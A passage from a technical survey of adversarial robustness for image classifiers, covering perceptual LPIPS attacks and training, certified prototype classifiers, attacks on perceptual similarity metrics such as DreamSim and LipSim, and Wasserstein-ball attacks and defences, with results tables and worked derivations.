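| PPGD, LPIPS 0.5 | 9% | 68.6% |
| LPA, LPIPS 0.5 | 27% | 98.4% |

The average LPIPS distance of an attack's images, measured with AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. This is strong evidence that LPIPS ranks kinds of attack roughly as people do. However, the correlation is between averages, and a perturbation set has to be right for each image.

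The table shows that participants noticed changes from LPA three times as often as changes from PPGD, although both attacks used the same radius. At a radius of 1, they called 45% of the LPA pairs different. LPIPS balls of the sizes used in practice therefore contain many visible changes. Participants judged only whether two images looked the same, so the study does not measure how often such a ball contains an image of another class.

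Later researchers are more careful about what LPIPS can show. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) treats a lower LPIPS value as evidence of less measured distortion, but not that people cannot see the change. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) works with newer distances based on the large pretrained models CLIP and DINO, and notes that adversarial changes can also fool LPIPS.

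### Results in 2020

Laidlaw and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class. On ImageNet-100, union accuracy covers all five attacks that do not use LPIPS, at the sizes in the table above. The figures below are percentages, and the last column is accuracy under LPA at an AlexNet radius of 0.5.

| Training, ImageNet-100 | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union | LPA |
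|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| PAT, self-measured | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

Without training on any of the five attacks, PAT reached a union accuracy of 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training. Most of the gain comes from StAdv and ReColorAdv. Against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and JPEG attacks, the self-measured network was slightly worse than the one trained on ℓ2 attacks.

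Laidlaw and colleagues explain the wider protection by comparing distances. Images from the different attacks lie at very different ℓp distances from their originals, so a single norm ball would have to be very large to cover them all. Their LPIPS distances are similar, so a ball of moderate LPIPS radius covers most of them.

On CIFAR-10, the union covers four attacks, because the test left out JPEG. The ℓ∞ radius is 8/255 and the ℓ2 radius is 1.

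| Training, CIFAR-10 | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| All four attacks, worst one per image | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| PAT, self-measured | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

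The model with the best union accuracy, 27.8%, had a clean accuracy of 71.6%, compared with 94.8% for ordinary training. The self-measured variant did about as well as training on all four attacks at once, which took four times as long.

The AlexNet variant beat the networks trained specifically on StAdv and on ReColorAdv on those same attacks. The self-measured variant did so only on ReColorAdv, with 71.0% against 65.0%. Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that PAT's advantage came from training on a wider set of perturbations, so they trained networks against each attack at double its usual size. These networks did better than PAT on the attacks they were trained against, for example with 76.1% against 64.5% on StAdv.

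All of these figures are accuracies under attack, so they do not guarantee robustness to untried attacks. They are upper bounds on the certified accuracy that a sound method could reach. Even for the most resistant networks, LPA found a counterexample within an AlexNet radius of 0.5 for all but 9.8% of the CIFAR-10 images and all but 2.4% of the ImageNet-100 images.

### What later work has found

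Before PAT, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) found in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* that existing defences gave little protection against attacks absent from training. Training on a single norm still has this weakness. In *ADBM* (2024), two ImageNet-100 networks trained on ℓ∞ attacks kept 47.2% and 50.3% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, but only 3.6% and 3.9% against ℓ1 attacks.

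PAT did less well in a broader test. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 16 CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack, including PPGD and LPA, at 20 strengths each. It divided each network's accuracy by that of a small network trained directly on the same attack and multiplied the result by 100. By its worst score over the 180 attacks, PAT ranked second, with only 3.04. The top network, trained on the LPIPS ball with an added penalty term, scored 3.30. The best average score was 67.76, from a network trained on three norms with extra data. A single strong attack can decide the worst-case score, but all 16 networks did worse than random guessing on their worst attack. Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to resist.

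Newer training methods reach similar union accuracies without a perceptual distance. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, train on ℓ2 attacks and add a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's score vector. This raised union accuracy on CIFAR-10 over ℓ2, ℓ∞, StAdv and ReColorAdv attacks from 1.24% to 31.27%, with 89.43% clean accuracy. Both figures are higher than PAT's, but the ℓ2 radius was 0.5 instead of 1 and the architecture was different, so the results are not directly comparable.

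Adding eight more types of attack, such as simulated snow and elastic distortion, lowered the union accuracy of plain ℓ2 training to 0.10%. The best network trained with a penalty reached 8.36%, below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

Another group of defences cleans the image before classifying it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) adds noise to the input and removes it with a diffusion model. Compared with PAT and another defence against unseen attacks, it reported gains on CIFAR-10 of 30% on ℓ∞, 36% on ℓ2 and 5.4% on StAdv. Much of the apparent robustness of such defences came from weak evaluation, since their random noise and long computations make it hard for attacks to get useful gradients. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that later tests found the gains overestimated, and that accuracy fell to 16.8%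 once the evaluators controlled the randomness.

Perceptual attacks do even more damage to these defences. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes guided by distances such as LPIPS, reduced two standard purification defences to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. It also reports that its own purification method is substantially more robust to this attack. Other recent purification papers, such as *DBLP* (2025) and *AMRM-Pure* (2026), test "unseen threats" by training on ℓ∞ attacks and evaluating on ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Good results on these tests do not show that a defence withstands spatial, colour or perceptual changes.

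## Certificates for perceptual balls and for the distance itself

Perceptual adversarial training provides no certificates, and robustness is harder to prove for an LPIPS ball than for a norm ball. An LPIPS ball contains all images whose features in a second neural network are close to those of the original image, so it has no simple shape in pixel space from which bound propagation could start. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) avoided this difficulty by using a classifier that classifies images by the same distance that defines the ball. To their knowledge, theirs were the first certificates for LPIPS balls.

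### Half the difference between two distances

A nearest-prototype classifier stores labelled reference points, called prototypes, and gives each input the label of the closest one under a distance d. Training adjusts the prototypes, so the classifier needs far fewer of them than there are training images.

Let d⁺ be the distance from an input x to the nearest prototype of the right class, and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. An adversary replaces x with some x′ at a distance of at most r. The triangle inequality, by which a detour is never shorter than the direct route, limits the effect:

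- x′ is at most d⁺ + r away from the right-class prototype that was nearest to x
- x′ is at least d⁻ − r away from every wrong-class prototype

The label cannot change while d⁺ + r is smaller than d⁻ − r, so the certified radius is

R = (d⁻ − d⁺)/2.

If d⁺ = 0.30 and d⁻ = 0.80, then R = 0.25. At that radius both distances could reach 0.55, producing a tie.

Sascha Saralajew and colleagues proved this bound in 2020 for distances that behave like norms. Voráček and Hein showed that the triangle inequality is enough, so the inputs need not be vectors. Their proof also allows a distance of zero between two different images, which LPIPS can produce.

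The triangle inequality is easy to lose, however, for example by squaring the distances. The points 0, 1 and 2 on a line have squared distances 1, 1 and 4, and 4 is more than 1 + 1. A certificate computed from squared distances can therefore be false. Suppose the input and the right-class prototype are at 0, and a wrong-class prototype is at 2. The squared distances are 0 and 4, so the formula gives a radius of 2. The point 1.2 lies inside that radius, at a squared distance of 1.44 from the input, but it is closer to the wrong prototype (0.64) than to the right one (1.44). With ordinary distances, the formula gives a radius of 1, which is where the label changes.

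The original form of LPIPS is a squared distance, but Voráček and Hein use the unsquared, unweighted form of Laidlaw and colleagues. That form satisfies the triangle inequality, so their certificate is valid. Anyone who applies the formula to the output of a squared LPIPS implementation has to take the square root first.

### Tighter radii in feature space

The half-difference is needlessly cautious when the distance is Euclidean. It assumes that the adversary can move straight away from one prototype and straight towards the other in the same step, which is possible only if the input lies on the line between them. In Euclidean space, the points at equal distance from two prototypes form a hyperplane, and the distance from x to this hyperplane is

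((d⁻)² − (d⁺)²)/(2D),

where D is the distance between the two prototypes. In the example above, with prototypes 0.60 apart, this gives (0.64 − 0.09)/1.2 = 0.46, nearly twice the earlier radius. D cannot exceed 0.80 + 0.30 = 1.10, and at that value the formula returns 0.25, so the new bound is never worse. With many prototypes, one can fix the nearest right-class prototype, compute the bound against every wrong-class prototype and keep the smallest result.

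For a classifier with 4,000 prototypes on MNIST, using ordinary ℓ2 distance between pixels, the hyperplane formula raises the average certified radius from 0.39 with the half-difference to 1.86. The exact average is 1.99.

For LPIPS, Voráček and Hein tighten the bound further. A counterexample must be an image, so AlexNet must be able to produce its feature vector. Testing this exactly is intractable, but every such vector has two properties that are easy to check. After normalisation, the channel values at each position form a vector of fixed length, and none of them is negative. In two dimensions, the adversary therefore has to stay on a quarter of a circle. If the input and the right prototype are at (1, 0) and the wrong prototype is at (0, 1), the hyperplane is 0.71 away, but the nearest point on both the hyperplane and the circle is 0.77 away.

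These constraints make the search for the nearest counterexample nonconvex, so Voráček and Hein solve a simpler dual problem with a single unknown. The dual value is always a lower bound on the true distance, so the certificate remains sound. It is incomplete because the search still includes feature vectors that no image produces. Voráček and Hein report that the constraints greatly improve certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

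Training maximises the average certified radius of the training images, with each radius capped to keep a few very large ones from making up for many small ones.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Prototype classifiers of photographs work poorly with pixel distances. An ℓ2 prototype classifier trained by the method of Saralajew and colleagues classifies 48.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while Voráček and Hein reached 80.3% with LPIPS. The table compares the LPIPS classifier with the AlexNet variant of perceptual adversarial training from Laidlaw and colleagues.

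| CIFAR-10 | Prototypes in LPIPS space | Perceptual adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80.3% | 71.6% |
| Certified accuracy, LPIPS ball | 40.5% | none |
| Accuracy under LPA, LPIPS ball | 70.3% | 9.8% |
| Accuracy under attack, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0% | 28.7% |
| Accuracy under attack, ℓ2 radius 1 | 0% | 33.3% |

The LPIPS rows are comparable only if both teams used the same ball. Both used the same formula, without channel weights, and the AlexNet architecture. The 9.8% is for a radius of 0.5. Voráček and Hein do not state a radius beside their 40.5%, but they compare it directly with the 9.8%, which implies the same radius. However, the AlexNets may have been trained on different data, which would give them different parameters and therefore different balls at the same radius. Laidlaw and colleagues used an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 for perceptual training on CIFAR-10, and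 one trained on ImageNet for their comparison with human judgement. Voráček and Hein describe theirs only as the network that Zhang and colleagues had suggested.

If the balls do match, the result is strong, because it compares a proven lower bound for one classifier with an upper bound for the other. The prototype classifier has an advantage by design, since its output depends on the image only through φ, whereas the scores of a perceptually trained ResNet-50 can change sharply even when φ barely changes.

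The true robust accuracy of the prototype classifier on the LPIPS ball lies between 40.5% and 70.3%. The certificate is probably too conservative for some images, but LPA may also be weaker against this classifier than against the networks for which Laidlaw and colleagues developed it.

### Invisible changes outside the certified ball

The proof does not cover the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks in the last two rows of the table. Under these attacks, the prototype classifier's accuracy is 49%, 23%, 2% and 0% at ℓ∞ radii of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and 51%, 29%, 5% and 0% at ℓ2 radii of 0.14, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

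These failures are consistent with the certificates. If 40.5% of test images have a certificate and only 2% withstand attacks of size 4/255, then at least 38.5% have both a certificate and a counterexample within 4/255, and each of these counterexamples must lie outside the certified LPIPS ball. Yet when Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of larger photographs that differed by ℓ∞ changes of this size, the participants called only 11% of the pairs different. The LPIPS ball therefore omits many changes that people would hardly notice, which is the fault perceptual distances were meant to correct.

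This happens because nothing limits how far φ moves when the pixels change slightly. The normalisation step in LPIPS makes this worse. Changing the channel values at one position from (0.003, 0.004) to (0.004, 0.003) has the same effect as changing them from (3, 4) to (4, 3), although the activations move a thousand times less. A tiny change in activations close to zero can therefore produce a large LPIPS distance.

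Laidlaw and colleagues found that robustness to LPIPS attacks carries over to other attacks. Voráček and Hein call this an open question because, compared with the perceptually trained network, their classifier withstands LPIPS attacks far better but pixel attacks far worse. The radius may explain this. The other attacks on CIFAR-10 had an average AlexNet distance of 1.13, so most of them fall outside a ball of radius 0.5. The perceptually trained network was trained at radius 1, and some of its training images fell outside even that ball.

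### Attacking the distance directly

An attacker can also target a perceptual distance without any classifier. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023), Abhijay Ghildyal and Feng Liu took a reference image and two distorted versions of it, then slightly altered the version that the distance rated as closer until the distance rated the other one as closer. Every distance they tested was susceptible to common attacks. Images they altered by moving pixels to fool LPIPS also fooled other distances.

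*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) measured the damage for newer distances. It used NIGHT, a collection of image triplets in which people have chosen which of two variants looks more like a reference image. A distance's score is the share of triplets on which it agrees with people, and guessing would score 50%. DreamSim, the best distance at the time, combines the feature vectors of three large pretrained networks (CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO). The distance between two images is one minus the cosine of the angle between their combined vectors. The attack changed only the reference image, within an ℓ2 ball.

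| Score on NIGHT | No attack | ℓ2 = 0.5 | ℓ2 = 1 | ℓ2 = 2 | ℓ2 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 46.3% | 16.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| OpenCLIP | 95.5% | 72.3% | 42.3% | 11.8% | 3.3% |
| DINO | 94.5% | 81.9% | 59.0% | 19.3% | 6.4% |
| CLIP | 93.9% | 29.9% | 8.4% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| LipSim | 85.6% | 82.9% | 79.8% | 72.2% | 61.8% |

An ℓ2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image, alters each value by only about a third of one step on the 0–255 scale. DreamSim agrees with people most often on unaltered images but falls below chance under changes of this size, while DINO still scores 82%. So agreement with people on ordinary images is not evidence that a distance is hard to fool.

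In a second experiment, Ghazanfari and colleagues ignored the human choices and altered each image to move its feature vector as far as possible from its starting point. On 500 ImageNet images, an ℓ2 change of 1 raised the average DreamSim distance from the original image from 0 to about 0.6, a distance normally found between images with different content. Someone could use this attack to get a copied image past a filter based on DreamSim.

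### From a radius in feature space to a radius in pixels

A bound on how much φ can stretch distances would turn a feature-space certificate into a pixel-space one. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) state the rule as a theorem in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*. If a classifier on feature vectors is safe within a distance ε of φ(x), and φ stretches distances from x by a factor of at most L, then the whole model is safe within ε/L of x in the input space. This holds because an input within ε/L of x has a feature vector within L·(ε/L) = ε of φ(x). For example, a feature-space radius of 0.25 with L = 5 gives a pixel radius of 0.05.

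A smaller L does not necessarily give a larger radius. Halving every feature vector halves L, but also halves the distances to the prototypes and therefore ε, so the ratio stays the same. To increase the radius, the network has to keep the classes apart without amplifying small changes.

Khan and colleagues try to achieve this through training. They create one neighbour of each training image by adding Gaussian noise, and add a penalty to the loss when the two feature vectors are further apart than L times the pixel distance. This adds one forward pass per batch, much less computation than adversarial training, but the trained networks often break the bound. At a target of L = 0.032, the constraint failed on 25% of sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, where the average ratio of feature distance to pixel distance was 0.081. Raising the weight of the penalty tenfold cut the CIFAR-10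 failures to 40%, but clean accuracy fell from 75.5% to 67.0%. Khan and colleagues therefore describe the networks' robustness as empirical, not certified.

Even a failure rate of zero on random neighbours would be weak evidence, because random noise hardly ever points in the worst direction, whereas an attack searches for it. For example, a linear map on the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image that stretches one direction by 100 and sends all others to zero has a Lipschitz constant of 100. A random direction is almost perpendicular to the stretched one, so the typical stretch is only 100/√3072, or about 1.8.

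The method improved accuracy under attack on MNIST. With prototypes on top of the constrained network, accuracy was about 53% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.20, where every unconstrained model was close to zero. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, where the average ℓ2 change needed to flip a label was 0.194 both with and without the constraint. The evaluation used only three attacks with one random start each, so stronger attacks could lower these figures.

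### LipSim: a distance with a built-in bound

LipSim enforces L = 1 through its architecture, so it needs no sampling. It uses the same kind of layers as Lipschitz classifiers, which provably never increase ℓ2 distances. Ghazanfari and colleagues first trained the network on unlabelled ImageNet images to reproduce DreamSim's feature vectors. They then fine-tuned it on the human choices in NIGHT with a loss that rewards a clear margin between the two variants.

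The network must also output feature vectors of length 1. LipSim adds a constant shift that makes its outputs long, then projects them onto the unit ball. The projection shortens any vector longer than 1 and stretches none, whereas dividing each vector by its length, as LPIPS does, would stretch short ones. If an output is still shorter than 1 after the shift, LipSim abstains, which never happened on NIGHT. The proof also requires a length of at least 1 for every altered image in the ball. Since the network is 1-Lipschitz, an output of length 1 + r guarantees this up to a radius of r, but an output that only just reaches 1 does not.

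Let x be the reference image and x₀ and x₁ the two variants, with x₁ the closer one. For vectors of length 1, the distance d(x, x₁) is 1 − ⟨f(x), f(x₁)⟩, where the angle brackets denote the inner product. The margin between the variants is therefore

M = d(x, x₀) − d(x, x₁) = ⟨f(x), f(x₁) − f(x₀)⟩.

If the reference image changes by δ, f(x) moves by at most ‖δ‖₂, so M changes by at most ‖δ‖₂ · ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂. LipSim's choice between the variants is then safe within

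R = M / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂.

If the distances are 0.30 and 0.20 and the variants' feature vectors are 0.5 apart, R is 0.10/0.5 = 0.20. The general rule for Lipschitz classifiers would give only M/2 = 0.05, because it does not account for how similar the two variants are.

This formula is Voráček and Hein's hyperplane bound with f(x₀) and f(x₁) as the two prototypes, carried over to pixels by the ε/L rule with L = 1. It does not depend on the triangle inequality, which LipSim's distance violates. That distance, one minus the cosine, is half the squared Euclidean distance between vectors of length 1, and squared distances can violate the triangle inequality. For the points 0, 1 and 2, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

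The table shows certified scores for the version of LipSim that imitates DreamSim. A triplet is certified if LipSim agrees with people on it and no change to the reference image within the given ℓ2 radius can alter LipSim's choice.

| Margin required in training | Natural score | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 35.4% | 11.2% |
| 0.4 | 83.3% | 65.4% | 43.7% | 21.1% |
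| 0.5 | 82.9% | 66.4% | 44.9% | 23.5% |

Versions that imitate DINO or OpenCLIP have similar certified scores. At a radius of 108/255 (about 0.42), the network with the best natural score has a certified score of 11.2%. The LipSim network with the same natural score reached 82.9% under the attack at the larger radius of 0.5. Part of this gap probably arises because the network stretches distances around real images by much less than its bound allows, and part may come from weak attacks.

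The certificate covers changes to the reference image only, with both variants held fixed. It is an ordinary ℓ2 certificate for a choice between two images, not a certificate for a perceptual ball. The bound on f also limits the LipSim distance between an image and its altered copy to ‖δ‖₂²/2, because it keeps their feature vectors within ‖δ‖₂ of each other. An ℓ2 change of 1 can therefore raise the distance to at most 0.5. Ghazanfari and colleagues found values close to zero for changes of this size.

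Randomized smoothing can also certify a distance. Center smoothing, which Aounon Kumar and Tom Goldstein proposed in 2021, computes the output for many noisy copies of the input and returns the centre of a ball that contains at least half of these outputs. The proof requires the triangle inequality. Perceptual distances that violate it require a weaker version. For squared distances, for example, the distance between two points can be up to twice the sum of their distances to a third point. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe the resulting bound as excessively loose.

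### Agreement with people, and its price

LipSim disagrees with people on 14.4% of unaltered NIGHT triplets, compared with 3.8% for DreamSim. The version with the best certified scores at every radius in the table disagrees on 17.1%. This is still better than the untuned version of CLIP, according to Ghazanfari and colleagues, but it is a large loss for a distance meant to match human judgement. In exchange, LipSim gives a guarantee at very small radii. An ℓ2 change of 36/255, spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image, shifts each value by less than a tenth of a step on the 0–255 scale.

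Other researchers have made perceptual distances more robust to attack without a proof. E-LPIPS, introduced by Markus Kettunen and colleagues in 2019, averages LPIPS over random transformations of the images. R-LPIPS, by Ghazanfari and colleagues, applies adversarial training to LPIPS.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) suggests that robustness need not reduce agreement with human judgements. It builds distances from adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models. The paper reports that these distances, without any tuning on human judgements, match those judgements better than existing distances do and hold up better under attack. LipSim's loss of agreement may therefore come more from its restricted architecture than from robustness itself. None of the three networks behind DreamSim has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so LipSim cannot use them and has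 to approximate them with its own layers.

A feature network with a proven bound would also fix the prototype certificate for perceptual balls. If φ never increases ℓ2 distances, every certified radius R in feature space also covers all pixel changes up to an ℓ2 size of R, so the counterexamples found at tiny pixel distances could no longer fall outside the ball. Khan and colleagues built a model of this kind, but they used a penalty, which doesn't prove a bound. Replacing the penalty with layers like LipSim's would prove one, but the resulting distance would agree with people less often.

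## Wasserstein balls around an image

The Wasserstein distance, often called the earth mover's distance, does not depend on a trained network that an attacker can exploit, as perceptual distances do. It treats an image's brightness as mass and measures the work needed to rearrange one image into another, so shifting the whole picture slightly counts as a small change.

### Distance as a transport problem

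Divide each pixel value by the sum of all pixel values, so that the image x becomes a list of masses that add up to 1. A transport plan Π states how much mass Π_ij moves from pixel i to pixel j, and C_ij is the cost of moving one unit of mass along that route. For the 1-Wasserstein distance, C_ij is the distance between the two pixel positions. The distance between x and x′ is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns one into the other:

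W(x, x′) = min Σ Π_ij·C_ij, subject to Π_ij ≥ 0, Σ_j Π_ij = x_i and Σ_i Π_ij = x′_j.

The last two conditions ensure that the plan uses exactly the mass in x and delivers exactly the mass in x′.

Moving 0.1 of the mass by one pixel gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.1, and moving it by two pixels gives 0.2. The ℓ1 difference is 0.2 both times, because one pixel loses 0.1 and another gains 0.1, and the other ℓp norms are also unaffected by how far the mass moves.

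In ℓ2 distance, the upright 1 discussed earlier was closer to a 7 than to a copy of itself shifted by one pixel. The Wasserstein distance reverses this order. The shift moves all the mass by one pixel, so its Wasserstein distance is 1. Turning the 1 into a 7, drawn slightly dimmer to keep the total mass the same, moves 2/7 of the mass from the stroke to the new bar and gives a distance between 2.9 and 4. However, a 1 shifted by four pixels is at distance 4, so every ball around the original that contains it also contains the 7. The Wasserstein distance ranks small changes better than norms do, but no radius separates all harmless changes from all label changes.

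Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed the Wasserstein ball as a perturbation set for single images. Other researchers use the same distance to compare whole data distributions. Wong et al. also give an example of a change that is small in ℓ∞ but that the ball leaves out. If an image is white on the left and black on the right, making every pixel a little greyer moves mass halfway across the image. In colour images, they allow mass to move only within its own colour channel.

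### The Sinkhorn attack

The attack is a form of projected gradient descent, and projecting onto a Wasserstein ball means solving an optimisation problem over transport plans. A plan for a single 32×32 colour channel has more than a million entries, so solving this problem exactly at every step with a general-purpose solver would take far too long.

Wong and colleagues add an entropy term, which favours plans that spread mass evenly. The optimal plan then has the form

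Π_ij = exp(α_i)·exp(−ψC_ij − 1)·exp(β_j).

The algorithm cycles through three updates. It adjusts the α values until the mass leaving each pixel matches x, then the β values until the mass arriving at each pixel matches the projected image. Finally, it raises the penalty ψ if the plan's transport cost exceeds the radius and lowers ψ if the cost is below it. This extends the Sinkhorn iteration, a standard way to approximate Wasserstein distances by rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix. To save more time, the algorithm lets each pixel send mass only within the 5×5 window around it. On CIFAR-10, the updates usually converge in 30 to 40 rounds.

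An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 94.7% accuracy on clean images. The attack fooled it on 25% of images at a radius of 0.01 and cut its accuracy to 3% at a radius of 0.1, which corresponds to moving 10% of the mass by one pixel. A network adversarially trained against the attack had 80.7% clean accuracy and 76% accuracy under attack at the same radius. The accuracy of a smaller network with certified training for an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 fell only from 66% to 61%, although it was not trained on Wasserstein attacks.

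On MNIST, rounding every pixel to black or white barely improved robustness to the Wasserstein attack, because the attack can move a white pixel's entire mass to a neighbouring pixel.

### Corrections to the ball and the attack

Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, found a flaw in the definition of the ball. Because the definition normalises both images, it ignores total brightness, and a dimmed copy is at distance zero from the original. Dividing all pixel values by 30 made the adversarially trained MNIST network of Wong and colleagues misclassify 86% of the test set. The attack itself had always restored the original brightness, so the training never covered this change. The corrected ball contains every image x′ that meets three conditions:

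- W(x, x′) ≤ ε
- x′ has the same total mass as x
- every pixel value of x′ lies between 0 and 1

After each projection, the 2019 attack clipped pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, as attacks on norm balls do. This was another error, because clipping removes mass and can push the image out of the Wasserstein ball. It rarely mattered at first, since the attack often used less than half of its allowed distance. When Hu and colleagues built a stronger attack, clipping put its images over the allowed distance by 50% on average and in some cases by more than 200%. They therefore added the pixel range constraint to the projection.

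Their attack also takes larger steps and uses the gradient itself, whereas the 2019 attack used only the sign of each entry. The average radius needed to fool an undefended MNIST network fell from 0.443 to 0.135, with almost no increase in running time.

Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, traced much of the 2019 attack's weakness to its approximate projection. In one test, they took two random vectors at a Wasserstein distance of 0.797 and projected one onto a ball of radius 1 around the other. Projection should leave a point inside the ball unchanged, but the Sinkhorn projection moved it to a distance between 0.356 and 0.555, depending on the strength of the entropy term. When the attack takes small steps, the projection therefore keeps moving it back towards the original image.

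Wu and colleagues search over transport plans instead of images. The adversarial image is then the mass that arrives at each pixel, and the constraints on the plan are linear. They use two methods:

- **Exact projection.** A single unknown, λ, sets the price of transport. For any fixed λ, the problem splits into one small problem per source pixel, which sorting solves exactly. The algorithm raises λ if the plan is too expensive, lowers it otherwise, and typically finishes after 15 halvings of the search interval.
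- **Frank–Wolfe.** This method needs no projection. It finds the allowed plan that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear, then moves part of the way towards that plan. An average of two allowed plans is also allowed, so the search never leaves the ball.

Both attacks end by enforcing the pixel range. Without this step, some MNIST pixels reached 4.1 on a scale where 1 is white. The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, in percent, at five radii.

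| Attack | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinkhorn, 2019 setting | 93.0 | 91.3 | 89.5 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Sinkhorn, weaker entropy term | 89.9 | 84.5 | 78.3 | 71.9 | 65.6 |
| Frank–Wolfe | 33.5 | 13.6 | 7.2 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Exact projection | 30.3 | 10.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The exact attack at a radius of 0.005 matches the 2019 Sinkhorn attack at 0.1, even though the Sinkhorn attack had the advantage of not having to keep its images within the pixel limit. On the first 100 ImageNet validation images, a radius of 0.001 was enough to reduce a ResNet-50's accuracy from 72% to 9%.

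The stronger attacks also show that earlier defences can be less robust than they seemed. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network of Wong and colleagues keeps 95.0% accuracy under the Sinkhorn attack at a radius of 0.1, but only 1.1% under the exact attack. An undefended network keeps 63.4%, so the training made the network more fragile. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network does better than an undefended one, keeping about 42% accuracy at a radius of 0.005. Wu and colleagues raised this to 56.8% by training with Frank–Wolfe, with 82.6% clean accuracy.

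Wong and colleagues had observed that Wasserstein perturbations follow the shapes in the image, unlike ℓ∞ noise, but Wu and colleagues attribute this to the entropy term. When that term is large, each pixel spreads its mass evenly over its neighbours, so the exchanges cancel out in flat regions and leave a trace only at edges. With exact or nearly exact methods, the perturbations are sparse and move only a few pixels.

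Accuracy under even the corrected attacks may overstate robustness. The CIFAR-10 network that Hu and colleagues trained had 43% accuracy under their attack at one radius and still 43% at eight times that radius, probably because the attack stopped improving.

### Robustness to shifts and rotations

The ball was meant to cover natural changes that norms measure badly. Hu and colleagues computed how much some of these changes cost on MNIST:

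| Change to an MNIST digit | Average Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| Blur, 3 pixels wide | 0.3 |
| Rotation by 5° | 0.5 |
| Rotation by 10° | 0.8 |
| Shift by 5% of the width | 1.0 |
| Rotation by 20° | 1.5 |
| Shift by 20% of the width | 4.2 |

Their averages for CIFAR-10 are similar, at 1.0 for the smallest shift and 3.7 for the largest. However, their definition normalises each colour channel separately, so these values are not on the same scale as the CIFAR-10 radii in the other papers.

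Adversarial training on the Wasserstein ball helped little with these changes. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on slightly blurred images from 35.1% to 69.5%, but it lowered accuracy on small shifts and small rotations on both datasets, partly because clean accuracy fell. Hu and colleagues suggest that the training radius was too small. They also note that the ball is much broader than the natural changes, which move neighbouring pixels in similar directions, whereas an attacker can move each bit of mass independently. Limiting how unevenly mass moves would narrow the set, but the constraint they consider is not convex, so existing algorithms cannot easily handle it. The 5×5 windows used for speed make the set too narrow in another way, because they exclude any shift of more than two pixels.

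### Why bound propagation fails

Wong and colleagues also looked for a certificate but found an obstacle to using bound propagation. The method starts from an interval for each pixel, and on a Wasserstein ball these intervals cover almost the full range of pixel values.

In a digit made of 100 white pixels, each white pixel holds 0.01 of the mass. Moving one white pixel's mass to a black neighbour changes the image by a Wasserstein distance of 0.01. In a ball of radius 0.01, any white pixel at the edge of the stroke can therefore turn black, and any black pixel beside the stroke can turn white. The ball allows only one such move at a time, but interval bounds give each pixel its own range and so allow all of them at once. The resulting box contains images without the digit's outline, so no useful bound can hold over it. Wong and colleagues concluded that provable defences would need techniques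 that do not rely on interval bounds.

### Flows between neighbouring pixels

Later in 2019, Levine and Feizi's *Wasserstein Smoothing* gave what they believe to be the first certificate for this perturbation set. They use randomized smoothing but add the noise to movements of mass instead of to pixel values.

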